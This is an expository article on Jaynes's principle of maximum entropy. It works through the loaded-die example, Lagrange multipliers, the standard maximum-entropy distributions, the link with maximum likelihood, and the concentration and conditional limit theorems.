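# The principle of maximum entropy: deriving probability distributions from constraints

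## The problem Jaynes set out to solve, and what entropy measures

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information does not determine them. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes (1922–1998) proposed it in 1957. Often someone knows a few averages and must choose one of the infinitely many probability assignments that match them. Jaynes's rule is to choose the assignment with the largest entropy, which measures how uncertain an assignment leaves the outcome. The rule came from the physics of heat and is now used in statistics, language processing and economics.

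A die has six possible states, the faces 1 to 6. A probability distribution, or distribution, gives each state a probability, and the six probabilities add up to one. The expected value, or mean, of a quantity is its average weighted by these probabilities. For a die, the mean is the sum of each face's number times its probability, which is 3.5 if the die is fair and every face has probability 1/6.

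Now suppose the die is loaded, and we know only that its mean is 4.5. Jaynes invented this problem as a simple illustration of his method, according to van Enk (2014) in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*. The mean doesn't determine the probability of a six, which could be anything from 0 to 0.7. If 4 and 5 each have probability 0.5, the mean is 4.5 and a six never comes up. If 1 has probability 0.3 and 6 has probability 0.7, the mean is also 4.5. There are six unknown probabilities but only two equations, one requiring the probabilities to add up to one and the other setting the mean to 4.5.

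### Probability as a state of knowledge

If a probability is only the long-run frequency of a face, then only more throws can answer the question. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, held instead that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical influence in the world. According to *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of his posthumous book, Jaynes traced this idea to James Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated probability as an extension of logic to cases where information is missing.

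On this view, two people can give the same event different probabilities without either being wrong, because they know different things. *Inference*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on information and entropy, gives the example of a test for the Huntington's disease gene that wrongly flags 2 percent of non-carriers and misses 1 percent of carriers. If a patient tests positive, a doctor who knows that one of the patient's parents carried the gene should put the probability that the patient carries it at 98 percent. Someone who knows nothing about the family and starts from a rate of one carrier in 2,000 people should put it at about 2.4 percent.

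Both calculations need a starting probability. The oldest rule for finding one is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the cases when nothing we know distinguishes them. This rule is enough for a die we know nothing about. It doesn't work for the loaded die, because equal probabilities give a mean of 3.5 and the loaded die's mean is 4.5.

Jaynes wanted an impersonal rule that would also cover the loaded die. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he required that two problems with the same information be assigned the same probabilities. Most statisticians of the time refused to use starting probabilities unless they came from frequency data. The "personalistic" school around Leonard Savage accepted them, but allowed two people with identical knowledge to start from different ones. Jaynes agreed with the majority that personal opinion had no place in applied statistics,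 but he agreed with Savage that starting probabilities were necessary.

He admitted that the requirement may look too trivial to have any content. But it already yields the principle of indifference. Take someone who knows only that a die has six faces, and swap the names of faces 2 and 5. What this person knows is the same after the swap as before it, so the probabilities must be the same too, which is possible only if 2 and 5 have equal probability. The same goes for every other pair of faces, and each gets 1/6. With the loaded die the argument fails, since a 2 and a 5 contribute differently to the mean and swapping them changes the problem. The requirement still demands a single answer there, but symmetry no longer supplies it. (A follower of Savage would deny that there has to be a single answer, and nothing in the mathematics forces the point.)

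### Entropy

Jaynes found the missing ingredient in the theory of communication. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, imagine someone who knows the probabilities of a set of events and nothing else about which will occur, and look for a measure of how uncertain that person is. The measure is the entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n states and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity −ln p is zero for a state that is certain and grows as the state becomes less probable, so we can think of it as the surprise of seeing that state. Entropy is the expected surprise, and a state with probability zero contributes nothing to it.

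For a fair coin, each side has a surprise of −ln 0.5 = 0.693, so the average is also 0.693. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, heads has a surprise of only 0.105 and tails has a surprise of 2.303, but tails is rare, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. Someone betting on this coin is less than half as uncertain as someone betting on the fair one. Each face of a fair die has a surprise of ln 6, so the entropy is 1.792. Shannon often used base 2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits; one bit is 0.693 in natural units.

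Several properties make the formula a believable measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero only when one state has all the probability. For n states, it is largest when they are all equally probable, and its value is then ln n. Moving probability from a more probable state to a less probable one always raises entropy if it makes the two more nearly equal. The entropies of independent events add, so two fair dice have an entropy of 3.584, twice that of one. Shannon also proved that this is the only formula, apart from a choice of unit, that meets three requirements for such a measure.

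Entropy differs from spread in the ordinary sense because its formula contains only the probabilities, not the numbers on the die's faces. A probability of one half each on 4 and 5 gives an entropy of 0.693, and so does one half each on 1 and 6, although those numbers are five apart. Entropy depends on how many states are still possible and how evenly the probability is distributed among them.

### The principle

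A constraint is a condition that the distribution must satisfy, most often a fixed expected value. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among all those that satisfy the constraints. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to one, this distribution gives every outcome the same probability, so the principle of indifference is a special case.

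The MIT notes give a small example. A restaurant sells a burger for $1, chicken for $2 and fish for $3. An analyst has lost the sales records and remembers only that the average price paid was $2.00. That average fits everybody ordering chicken, which has an entropy of zero, or half ordering burgers and half ordering fish, which has an entropy of 0.693. But an analyst who reported either would be claiming to know something the average cannot show, such as that nobody eats fish or that nobody eats chicken. An equal split among the three meals also fits, and the principle selects it because its entropy, 1.099, is the highest possible for three states.

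If the remembered average is $1.75, equal shares no longer fit. The two equations leave one share free to vary. If F is the share of fish, burgers have a share of 0.25 + F and chicken 0.75 − 2F, so F must lie between 0 and 0.375. The entropy is 0.562 at F = 0 and 0.662 at F = 0.375, where nobody orders chicken. It peaks between these values at about 1.05, with shares of 0.466 for burgers, 0.318 for chicken and 0.216 for fish. The cheapest meal is the most popular, as expected when the average is below $2.00, and all three meals have a positive share.

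Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, called the maximum-entropy distribution "the least biased estimate possible on the given information" and "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". "Biased" here has its everyday meaning of not impartial, rather than its technical meaning in statistics. The estimate is least biased because it assumes nothing beyond the constraints. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, puts this more carefully, describing the distribution as the least committal one about whatever the evidence leaves undetermined.

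The estimate may still be wrong. The restaurant's customers may never order fish, and an analyst who found that out would add it as a constraint and recalculate. The reasoning is also incomplete, because "assumes nothing more" here means "has the largest entropy". Someone who measured uncertainty with a different formula would pick a different distribution and could describe it in the same words. The principle therefore depends on the case for entropy as the right measure of uncertainty.

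A noncommittal distribution is not necessarily useful. In 1968, Jaynes gave the example of an impurity atom that can sit at any of many evenly spaced sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that a cosine that depends on the atom's position, and can range from −1 to 1, averages 0.3, so the atom moderately prefers some sites over others. Jaynes used the maximum-entropy distribution to estimate the square of the corresponding sine, which governs how the atom reflects neutrons. He got 0.48, where equal probabilities for all sites would have given 0.50. The constraint had hardly changed the estimate, and the distribution was so broad that he would say only that the true value probably lay between 0.13 and 0.83. When he changed the average cosine to 0.95, the estimate fell to 0.09, with the true value probably below 0.21. Jaynes concluded that the method reliably predicts only quantities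 for which the distribution has a sharp peak, so the distribution itself shows how far to trust a prediction.

### What counts as information

The method cannot use everything a person might know. Jaynes restricted it to what he called testable information: a piece of information is testable if, for any distribution someone proposes, there is a procedure that determines unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with it. He gave four examples, all about an unknown quantity, written θ except in the third:

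- θ is less than 6.
- The mean value of tanh⁻¹(1 − θ²) in previous measurements was 1.37.
- Laplace summed up his analysis of Saturn's mass as a bet of 11,000 to 1 that his error was less than a hundredth of the value.
- There is at least a 90 percent probability that θ is greater than 10.

A distribution satisfies the statement that θ is less than 6 if it puts no probability on 6 or above. The second example presumably uses a strange function to show that the average can be of anything, as long as we can compute it. The bet on Saturn becomes testable once we know exactly what Laplace meant by it, and Jaynes noted that the historical record of Laplace's calculation makes this easy. The last example, a statement about the distribution itself, is clearly testable, but a great many distributions satisfy it, so the original difficulty remains.

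As a contrasting example, Jaynes gave the statement that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100. The statement may well be relevant if Jones has good judgment, but no procedure can determine whether a given distribution agrees with it. Jaynes set such information aside and hoped that others would find a way to use it.

### Gibbs, Shannon and the papers of 1957

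The mathematics was half a century old when Jaynes published. In 1902 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs described physical systems using ensembles, imaginary collections of copies of a system spread over all its possible states. An ensemble is in effect a probability distribution, and Gibbs needed a rule for choosing one. *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) shows that Gibbs's choice for a system in thermal equilibrium has the smallest average logarithm of the probability among all distributions with a given mean energy. Entropy is this average with the sign reversed, so Gibbs's choice has the largest entropy.

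Claude Shannon arrived at the same formula in 1948 while asking how much information a source of messages produces. He recognised it as the entropy of statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure through the behaviour of large numbers of particles. But Shannon started with known probabilities and measured their uncertainty. Gibbs had a way of choosing probabilities, but only for physical systems, and he did not present it as a general method of reasoning.

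Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, quotes him calling it the most important work by any scientist since the discovery of the Dirac equation, which describes the electron in relativistic quantum theory. Many physicists thought much less of Shannon's work because it had given them no new results. Jaynes's *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I* began in 1951 as a private communication meant to persuade the physicist George Uhlenbeck. It appeared in *Physical Review* in May 1957, and a continuation followed in October.

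The two papers joined Gibbs's procedure to Shannon's interpretation. If entropy measures uncertainty, then Gibbs had been choosing the most uncertain distribution compatible with a known mean energy, and the same reasoning applies to other quantities and outside physics. Jaynes could then obtain the standard rules of statistical mechanics, including the Boltzmann distribution of energies, as a case of inference from incomplete information. He concluded that the rules needed no experimental support, since even if their results disagreed with experiment, they would still be the best estimates anyone could have made from the information available. But in 1968 he argued that the principle is most useful when observation contradicts it, because a mismatch is a sign that the constraints have left out something affecting the system, which a physicist can then look for.

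## How constraints are turned into a distribution

In the restaurant problem, fixing the average price at $1.75 left only one share free to vary, so we could find the maximum entropy by trying values. The loaded die leaves four of its six probabilities free. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximising a quantity under constraints, can handle any number of unknowns. For the die, however, we can find the form of the distribution more simply by shifting probability between faces.

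In the maximum-entropy distribution for a die with a mean of 4.5, we can move a tiny amount of probability, 2ε, from face 4 and give ε each to faces 3 and 5. The probabilities still add up to one, and the mean is still 4.5 because half of the moved probability goes down by one and half goes up by one. A small change δ in p changes −p ln p by about −(ln p + 1)δ, so the move changes the entropy, to first order, by ε(2 ln p₄ − ln p₃ − ln p₅). This must be zero, because otherwise the move or its reverse would increase the entropy, which is already at its maximum. So p₅/p₄ = p₄/p₃. The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so the probabilities change by a constant factor from each face to the next.

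This assumes that no face has probability zero, which is always true of the maximum-entropy distribution here. The quantity −(ln p + 1) grows without limit as p approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to a face that has none adds more entropy than the other faces lose. All three restaurant meals kept a positive share for the same reason.

### The general calculation

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, give the recipe for any number of constraints. Let p(x) be the probability of state x, and suppose we know the expected values F₁ to Fₘ of m quantities f₁(x) to fₘ(x). The die has a single such quantity, the number on the face, so f(x) = x and F = 4.5. Writing Σ for a sum over all states, the constraints are

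Σ p(x) = 1 and Σ p(x) fₖ(x) = Fₖ for each k from 1 to m.

Lagrange's method multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, its multiplier, and subtracts the result from the entropy:

L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) − α(Σ p(x) − 1) − λ₁(Σ p(x) f₁(x) − F₁) − … − λₘ(Σ p(x) fₘ(x) − Fₘ)

When the constraints hold, every bracket is zero and L is just the entropy. We can think of a multiplier as a price. If the average of f₁ goes over F₁, the distribution pays λ₁ for each unit of excess, and at the right price there is nothing to gain by breaking the constraint. We can then maximise L as though the probabilities were free. Setting its derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

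−ln p(x) − 1 − α − λ₁f₁(x) − … − λₘfₘ(x) = 0,

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − … − λₘfₘ(x)) / Z.

Here exp(y) means e to the power y. The factor 1/Z replaces exp(−1 − α), which is the same for every state. Since the probabilities must add up to one, Z has to be the sum of the exponentials:

Z = Σ exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − … − λₘfₘ(x))

This sum is the partition function, a name from statistical physics. It also gives us the equations for the multipliers. Differentiating ln Z with respect to λₖ brings down a factor of −fₖ(x) in each term, and dividing by Z turns the exponentials into probabilities, so the derivative is minus the expected value of fₖ. The multipliers therefore have to satisfy

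Fₖ = −∂ ln Z/∂λₖ for each k,

which is m equations for m unknowns. (Some authors, including Jaynes in 1968, write the exponent with plus signs. Their multipliers have the opposite sign and the last equation loses its minus.)

### The die with a mean of 4.5

For the die, p(n) = exp(−λn)/Z, which has the constant factor between successive faces that we found by trading probability between them. As van Enk points out, λ is positive when the mean is below 3.5, zero when it is 3.5, and negative when it is above 3.5. Its size has to be found numerically. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* does this for the same problem, and the result is λ = −0.37105 in the sign convention used here. Each face is then e^0.37105 = 1.449 times as probable as the one before it.

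| Face n | exp(−λn) | Probability | n × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 0.114 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 4.41 | 0.165 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 6.39 | 0.240 | 1.199 |
| 6 | 9.27 | 0.347 | 2.085 |
| Total | 26.66 | 1 | 4.500 |

The last column confirms the mean. The entropy is 1.614, against 1.792 for a fair die, so learning the mean removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty. Since e^1.614 is about 5.02, a roll of this die is about as uncertain as a fair choice among five options.

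Other distributions that look perfectly sensible come close. Suppose the probabilities rise along a straight line instead of by a constant factor: 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. The mean is again 4.5, and the entropy is 1.595. Nobody could reject these numbers by intuition, and the principle prefers the other set only because 1.614 is larger than 1.595. (Critics have disputed whether a long-run average of 4.5 justifies Jaynes's answer at all, which is a separate matter from the arithmetic.)

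The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the maximum entropy changes as the required mean increases. Raising the mean from 4.5 to 4.51 lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.0037. At a mean of 3.5 the multiplier is zero, because a fair die already has that mean.

### Why there is only one maximum

Setting derivatives to zero finds points where the entropy is level, which in general might be minima or only local peaks. *From Physics to Statistics* (Strimmer, 2026) rules out both possibilities with a short proof that uses the surprise −ln p from the definition of entropy and needs no calculus.

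For the die, the surprise of face n under the maximum-entropy distribution is ln Z + λn, or 3.2833 − 0.37105n. This is linear in n, so its average depends only on the mean. Suppose the die's true distribution is q, which also has a mean of 4.5. Someone who believes the maximum-entropy distribution will have an average surprise of 3.2833 − 0.37105 × 4.5 = 1.6136, whatever q is. Average surprise is smallest for someone who believes q, and that smallest value is the entropy of q. So the entropy of q can't exceed 1.6136, and it equals 1.6136 only if q is the maximum-entropy distribution. If q is given by the straight-line probabilities, the average surprise is 1.614 for someone who believes the maximum-entropy distribution and 1.595 for someone who believes q.

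The step about the smallest average surprise is Gibbs's inequality. It follows from ln y ≤ y − 1. With y = p/q, the average of the right-hand side over q is zero or less. The proof is the same with several constraints, since the surprise is then ln Z plus a weighted sum of the f's, whose averages are all fixed.

The strict concavity of entropy also shows that two different distributions can't tie for the largest entropy. Strict concavity means that the average of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their two entropies. Of the two extreme dice from earlier, the one that shows only 4s and 5s has an entropy of 0.693, and the one that shows only 1s and 6s has an entropy of 0.611. Averaging them gives a die with probabilities of 0.15, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, and an entropy of 1.345. Its mean is still 4.5, because expected values are linear in the probabilities.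 So if two distributions that satisfy the constraints tied for the largest entropy, their average would also satisfy the constraints and have more entropy than either, which is impossible.

That argument fails when the average of two distributions that satisfy a constraint can violate it. Suppose we know that some face of a die has probability one half, but not which one. Six distributions then maximize the entropy, each with one half on a different face and one tenth on each of the others, and the average of any two violates the constraint.

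### Finding the multipliers

Computer programs usually don't search through the probabilities. They minimise a function of the multipliers alone:

Γ(λ) = λ₁F₁ + … + λₘFₘ + ln Z(λ)

This function is the average surprise from Strimmer's proof, calculated for trial values of the multipliers. By Gibbs's inequality, its value is always at least as large as the entropy of any distribution that satisfies the constraints. For the die, λ = 0 gives ln 6 = 1.792, which is a correct but loose upper limit. Adjusting λ lowers the limit to a minimum of 1.614, which is the maximum entropy. Minimizing this function involves one unknown for each constraint instead of one for each state, so a problem with thousands of states and three constraints has only three unknowns.

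The slope of Γ in the direction of λₖ is the required mean Fₖ minus the mean under the trial distribution. With one constraint, the curvature is the variance of f, the average squared distance of f from its mean. A variance can't be negative, so Γ is convex (bowl-shaped), and a downhill search can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. *The Score Kalman Filter* (2026) adds the condition for a single lowest point, which is that no constraint is just a combination of the others.

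*Determination of the full statistics of quantum observables* (2018) used this approach to reconstruct the distribution of the number of photons from a few known averages. It minimised Γ by Newton's method, starting with all multipliers at zero. Each step divides the slope by the curvature and moves that far. For the die, the trial mean at λ = 0 is 3.5 and the variance is 2.917, so the first step goes to (3.5 − 4.5)/2.917 = −0.343. There the mean is 4.434 and the variance is 2.375, so the second step goes to −0.3706. The third reaches −0.3710, which is correct to four decimal places.

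Newton's method is convenient but not required. *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data* (2021) recommends gradient descent, which takes small steps straight downhill, but notes that any method for convex problems works. For continuous quantities, *On the computability of continuous maximum entropy distributions with applications* (2020) derives the same function with an integral in place of the sum.

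In large problems, the partition function Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every state. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers, and each further question doubles the number. *The Score Kalman Filter* avoids the sum for some continuous problems by score matching, which works with the slope of ln p(x) with respect to x. Since Z is the same for every x, it drops out of the slope. The multipliers found this way match the maximum-entropy ones when the known averages could have come from a distribution of the assumed form.

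### The standard distributions

Many of the distributions in statistics textbooks turn out to be maximum-entropy distributions for simple constraints. For continuous quantities, a density p(x) replaces the separate probabilities, and the probability of a range of values is the area under the density over that range. Sums become integrals, and the entropy becomes −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. (This integral, unlike the sum, depends on which variable we use to describe the quantity, so the results below hold for the variable x as it stands.)

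If we know only that x lies between a and b, there is no f in the exponent, so the density is constant at 1/(b − a).

Now let x be any positive number with a known mean μ, such as the time until the next bus. The exponent is −λx, and

Z = ∫ exp(−λx) dx = 1/λ,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Then ln Z = −ln λ, and minus its derivative is 1/λ, which has to equal μ. So λ = 1/μ, and the density is (1/μ) exp(−x/μ), the exponential distribution. If the average wait is 10 minutes, the probability of waiting more than 30 minutes is e⁻³, or 5 percent. DSPRelated's *Maximum Entropy Distributions* includes the usual check that this is a peak: the second derivative of the objective is −1/p(x), which is always negative.

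The bell-shaped Gaussian distribution comes from fixing the mean μ and the variance σ² of a number that can take any real value. We can use the single function f(x) = (x − μ)², whose expected value has to be σ². This time Z = √(π/λ), and minus the derivative of ln Z is 1/(2λ), so λ = 1/(2σ²). The density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²).

Someone who accepts the principle and knows only a mean and a variance must therefore use a Gaussian. This justification does not require the quantity to be a sum of many small independent effects, as the usual textbook one does.

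| Possible values | What is known | Maximum-entropy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| n separate states | nothing | uniform: 1/n each |
| a to b | nothing | uniform: 1/(b − a) |
| 0, 1, 2, … | mean μ | geometric: proportional to (μ/(1 + μ))ⁿ |
| positive numbers | mean μ | exponential: (1/μ) exp(−x/μ) |
| positive numbers | mean of x and mean of ln x | gamma: proportional to a power of x times an exponential |
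| all real numbers | mean μ and variance σ² | Gaussian |

The distribution depends on the set of possible values as well as the constraint. A known mean gives an exponential distribution on the positive numbers, a geometric one on the whole numbers from zero up, and the rising probabilities of our loaded die on the numbers 1 to 6.

### Redundant and contradictory constraints

Jaynes showed that users of the method don't need to check whether two pieces of information overlap. He imagined a Mr. A, who knows the expected values of two quantities, and a Mr. B, who also knows a third. If the third value is exactly what Mr. A's distribution predicts, its multiplier is zero and the two men have the same distribution. Otherwise Mr. B's distribution has less entropy than Mr. A's. For the loaded die, the distribution in the table predicts that the square of the number thrown will average 22.55. Adding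 a measured average of 22.55 as a constraint would therefore leave the distribution unchanged, but a measured average of 22.0 would require a new calculation.

Constraints can also overlap because one logically implies another. Opposite faces of a die add up to 7, so if the top face averages 4.5, the bottom face must average 2.5. Adding the bottom face's average as a second constraint doesn't change the distribution, but the two multipliers are no longer unique, since only their difference affects the probabilities. We can set the second multiplier to zero and solve for the first as before.

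If someone reports instead that the bottom face averages 3, no distribution can satisfy both constraints. The equations for the multipliers then have no solution, and Jaynes thought the method should break down here. A program minimising Γ would never reach a minimum, and the multipliers would diverge.

Contradictions between constraints are easy to miss. Predictive Science Lab sets an exercise on the loaded die that requires a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.2, and warns that it could take several hours to do right. The exercise has no solution, because every face of a die is at least 0.5 away from 4.5, so the variance must be at least 0.25.

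A variance of exactly 0.25 is possible only if 4 and 5 each have probability one half. The other faces then have probability zero, which no exponential with finite multipliers can produce. Goessmann and Eigel (2026) describe the general rule in *Tensor network representations of discrete maximum entropy distributions via mean polytopes*. The attainable sets of expected values form a solid shape with flat sides, and the exponential formula holds only in its interior. A maximum-entropy distribution still exists on the boundary, but it gives some states probability zero and has the exponential form only on the rest. For a die with a known mean, the shape is the interval from 1 to 6. The multiplier is −2.40 for a mean of 5.9 and −4.62 for a mean of 5.99, and it has no finite value for a mean of 6, which forces every throw to be a six.

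### When there is no maximum

With a finite number of states, a maximum always exists if any distribution satisfies the constraints, but with infinitely many states there may be none. Suppose x can be any real number and we know only that its mean is zero. The integral of exp(−λx) over the whole line is infinite for every λ, so Z doesn't exist. Entropy has no maximum here because a Gaussian with mean zero satisfies the constraint however wide it is, and its entropy grows without limit as it widens.

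In other cases the entropy has an upper limit that no distribution reaches. Let x be positive with a mean of 1. The exponential distribution then has the highest entropy, and its variance is also 1, so the expected value of x² is 2. Now suppose we learn that the variance is 2, which makes the expected value of x² equal to 3. We can keep the exponential distribution almost intact and put a probability of one in a million near x = 1,000. This adds 1 to the expected value of x² but only 0.001 to the mean, which a tiny adjustment corrects. The entropy hardly falls, and it falls even less if we use a smaller probability further out. There is always a distribution with higher entropy, so the problem has no solution. In practice, this means that a large variance alone is not enough to determine the shape of the tail.

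### The match with maximum likelihood

Statisticians also fit distributions to data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing a family of distributions and taking the member that gives the observed data the highest probability. The family here consists of all distributions of the form exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − … − λₘfₘ(x))/Z, one for each choice of the multipliers, and is called an exponential family.

Suppose we have N independent observations, and the sample average of each fₖ is Fₖ. Under a member of the family, the logarithm of the probability of the data, divided by N, is

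−λ₁F₁ − … − λₘFₘ − ln Z(λ).

This is −Γ(λ), so the multipliers that minimise Γ also maximise the likelihood, and the two methods give the same distribution. The data enter the formula only through the sample averages, so a million observations can be replaced by m numbers without changing the fit. Strimmer recounts that statisticians arrived at exponential families through this property in the 1930s, as the families in which a fixed number of summaries preserves all the information in the data about the parameters.

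In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2006) argues that the agreement between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood is not independent support for maximum entropy. The two methods agree only within the exponential family, and choosing which averages to use already determines the family. Suppose that 10,000 throws of a die produce 5,000 fours and 5,000 fives. The average is 4.5, so both methods return the distribution in the table, which gives a six a probability of 0.347 even though none came up. Maximum likelihood has found the best member of the family, but the family fits the data poorly. The average surprise of these throws is 1.614 under the returned distribution and 0.693 under one that copies the observed frequencies.

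Shalizi's own example is more troubling because the fitted distribution has exactly the right mean and still fails. Some exponential families describe random networks, and their distributions often have two separate peaks, with the expected value in the nearly empty region between them. If we fit such a distribution to one observed network, its averages match the network's and the likelihood is as high as the family allows, but the distribution would almost never produce a network like the one observed.

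## The counting argument: why most outcomes look like the maximum-entropy distribution

We have seen two sets of probabilities for a die with a mean of 4.5. The first rises by a constant factor from each face to the next and has an entropy of 1.614, while the second rises along a straight line and has an entropy of 1.595. Counting sequences of throws gives one reason why such a small difference should decide between them, without relying on the idea of uncertainty. Nearly all long sequences that average 4.5 have frequencies close to the first set, and hardly any have frequencies close to the second.

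In *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, Korbel (2026) shows the effect with five throws of a die. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences, of which 735 add up to 19. The values 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 give this total in 120 different orders, while 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 give it in only five, one for each position of the 3. If all the sequences are equally likely and we learn only the total, the first set of values is 24 times as probable as the second.

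### From multiplicity to entropy

The number of orders is the multiplicity, W. If face i comes up nᵢ times in N throws, then

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!).

N different things can be arranged in N! ways. Swapping two throws that show the same face doesn't give a new sequence, so we divide by nᵢ! for each face i, where nᵢ is the number of throws that show it. For example, the values 6, 5, 4, 2 and 2 can be arranged in 5!/2! = 60 ways.

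For large x, Stirling's approximation says that ln x! is about x ln x − x. When we put this into ln W, the −x terms cancel because the counts add up to N, which leaves

ln W ≈ N ln N − (n₁ ln n₁ + … + n₆ ln n₆).

If we write fᵢ = nᵢ/N for the frequency of face i, this becomes

(1/N) ln W ≈ −(f₁ ln f₁ + … + f₆ ln f₆).

The right-hand side is Shannon's entropy, calculated from frequencies instead of probabilities. We got it without any of Shannon's requirements for a measure of uncertainty. (Korbel also derives other entropies, for systems whose multiplicity has a different formula.)

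The approximation is poor when there are only a few throws. For the five throws 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the left-hand side is 0.957 and the entropy is 1.609. For 1,000 throws with the frequencies of the maximum-entropy die, the left-hand side is 1.598 and the entropy is 1.614.

Jaynes pointed out in 1968 that, when N is large, finding the probabilities with the largest entropy under the constraints therefore becomes the same problem as finding the frequencies that can arise in the most ways under those constraints. He also showed that if two sets of frequencies have entropies H and H′, the ratio of their multiplicities grows roughly as exp(N(H − H′)), so even a tiny difference in entropy matters after enough throws. The entropy of the constant-factor frequencies is only 0.018 higher than that of the straight-line ones, but they can arise in about five times as many ways in 100 throws and nearly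 70 million times as many in 1,000.

### The concentration theorem

Beating one rival isn't enough, because 1,000 throws can produce more than eight trillion different sets of counts. Jaynes's concentration theorem deals with all of them at once. Rau (2008), in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, derives it by noting that entropy falls with the square of the distance from its maximum, at least nearby, and then adding up the sequences at each distance. Among the sequences that satisfy the constraints, the fraction whose entropy is more than ΔH below the maximum is approximately

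(1/Γ(s + 1)) ∫ tˢ e⁻ᵗ dt, with s = (n − m − 3)/2,

where the integral runs from NΔH to infinity. Here n is the number of faces, m is the number of constraints apart from the one that makes the frequencies add up to one, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a die with a known average, n = 6 and m = 1, so s = 1 and the formula simplifies to

(1 + NΔH) exp(−NΔH).

This equals 0.05 when NΔH is 4.74. With 1,000 throws, ΔH is 0.0047, so about 95 percent of sequences that average 4.5 have an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614. One in 10,000 has an entropy below 1.602, and roughly one in four million has an entropy as low as that of the straight-line frequencies. With 10,000 throws, the 95 percent range is one-tenth as wide.

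The frequencies converge more slowly, with a spread that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The maximum-entropy distribution predicts 347 sixes in 1,000 throws, and about 95 percent of the permitted sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes.

Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015) stress in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* that the counting argument doesn't need probabilities. They count the ways of putting balls into bins. Five balls can go into three bins in 243 ways, which produce 21 different sets of bin counts. The six most even sets account for 150 of the 243 ways.

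Oikonomou and Grünwald also found the earlier theorems hard to use. Those theorems hold in the limit of many throws but don't give a number that is enough, and they require the constraints to hold exactly. An odd number of throws can't average exactly 4.5, so an exact theorem covers 1,000 throws but not 1,001. They let the constraints hold within a tolerance. The user also chooses how close to the maximum-entropy frequencies the arrangements should be, and what share of them should be that close. Their theorems then give a number of throws that is always enough. If the tolerance is too large compared with the chosen closeness, the concentration may disappear.

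### The probability of a single throw

Jaynes wanted probabilities for individual cases, but the counting argument describes frequencies in a long sequence. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) connects the two through a result now known as the conditional limit theorem. Suppose someone throws a fair die N times and tells us only that the average was 4.5. As N grows, the probability that the first throw was a six approaches its maximum-entropy value, 0.347, and the probabilities of the other faces approach theirs.

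The proof has two steps. First, imagine a die whose mean really is 4.5. For this die, hearing that the average was 4.5 tells us almost nothing about the first throw. The probability that the first throw was j, given the total, is the die's own probability of j multiplied by

(probability that the other N − 1 throws add up to 4.5N − j) / (probability that all N throws add up to 4.5N).

When N is large, it makes hardly any difference whether the other throws must add up to 4.5N − 1 or 4.5N − 6. The ratio is close to one for every j, so the first throw keeps its original probabilities.

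The second step turns the fair die into such a die. We multiply the probability of each face n by exp(−λn) and rescale, which probabilists call tilting. The probability of a four followed by a six then gains the factor exp(−4λ) × exp(−6λ) = exp(−10λ), as does the probability of two fives. Every sequence with the same total gets the same factor, so once we know the total, each sequence has the same probability under the tilted die as under the fair one. We can therefore choose the λ that gives the tilted die a mean of 4.5 and apply the first step to that die, whose face probabilities are the maximum-entropy distribution.

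The starting distribution can also be non-uniform. If a single throw originally has probabilities m(x), the limit is proportional to m(x) exp(−λx). Among all distributions with the required mean, this has the smallest relative entropy, Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)), which measures how far p departs from m.

A die has four faces marked 1, one marked 2 and one marked 3. If its throws average 2, the probabilities that a given throw shows 1, 2 or 3 approach 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 as the number of throws grows. Maximizing plain entropy over the three numbers would wrongly give one third each, because it ignores the three extra faces marked 1.

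### Sanov's theorem

Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with very rare averages, explains why relative entropy appears. A particular sequence with frequencies f has probability exp(N Σ fᵢ ln mᵢ), and there are about exp(N H(f)) such sequences. The probability of seeing those frequencies is the product of the two, about exp(−N D), where D is the relative entropy of f with respect to m.

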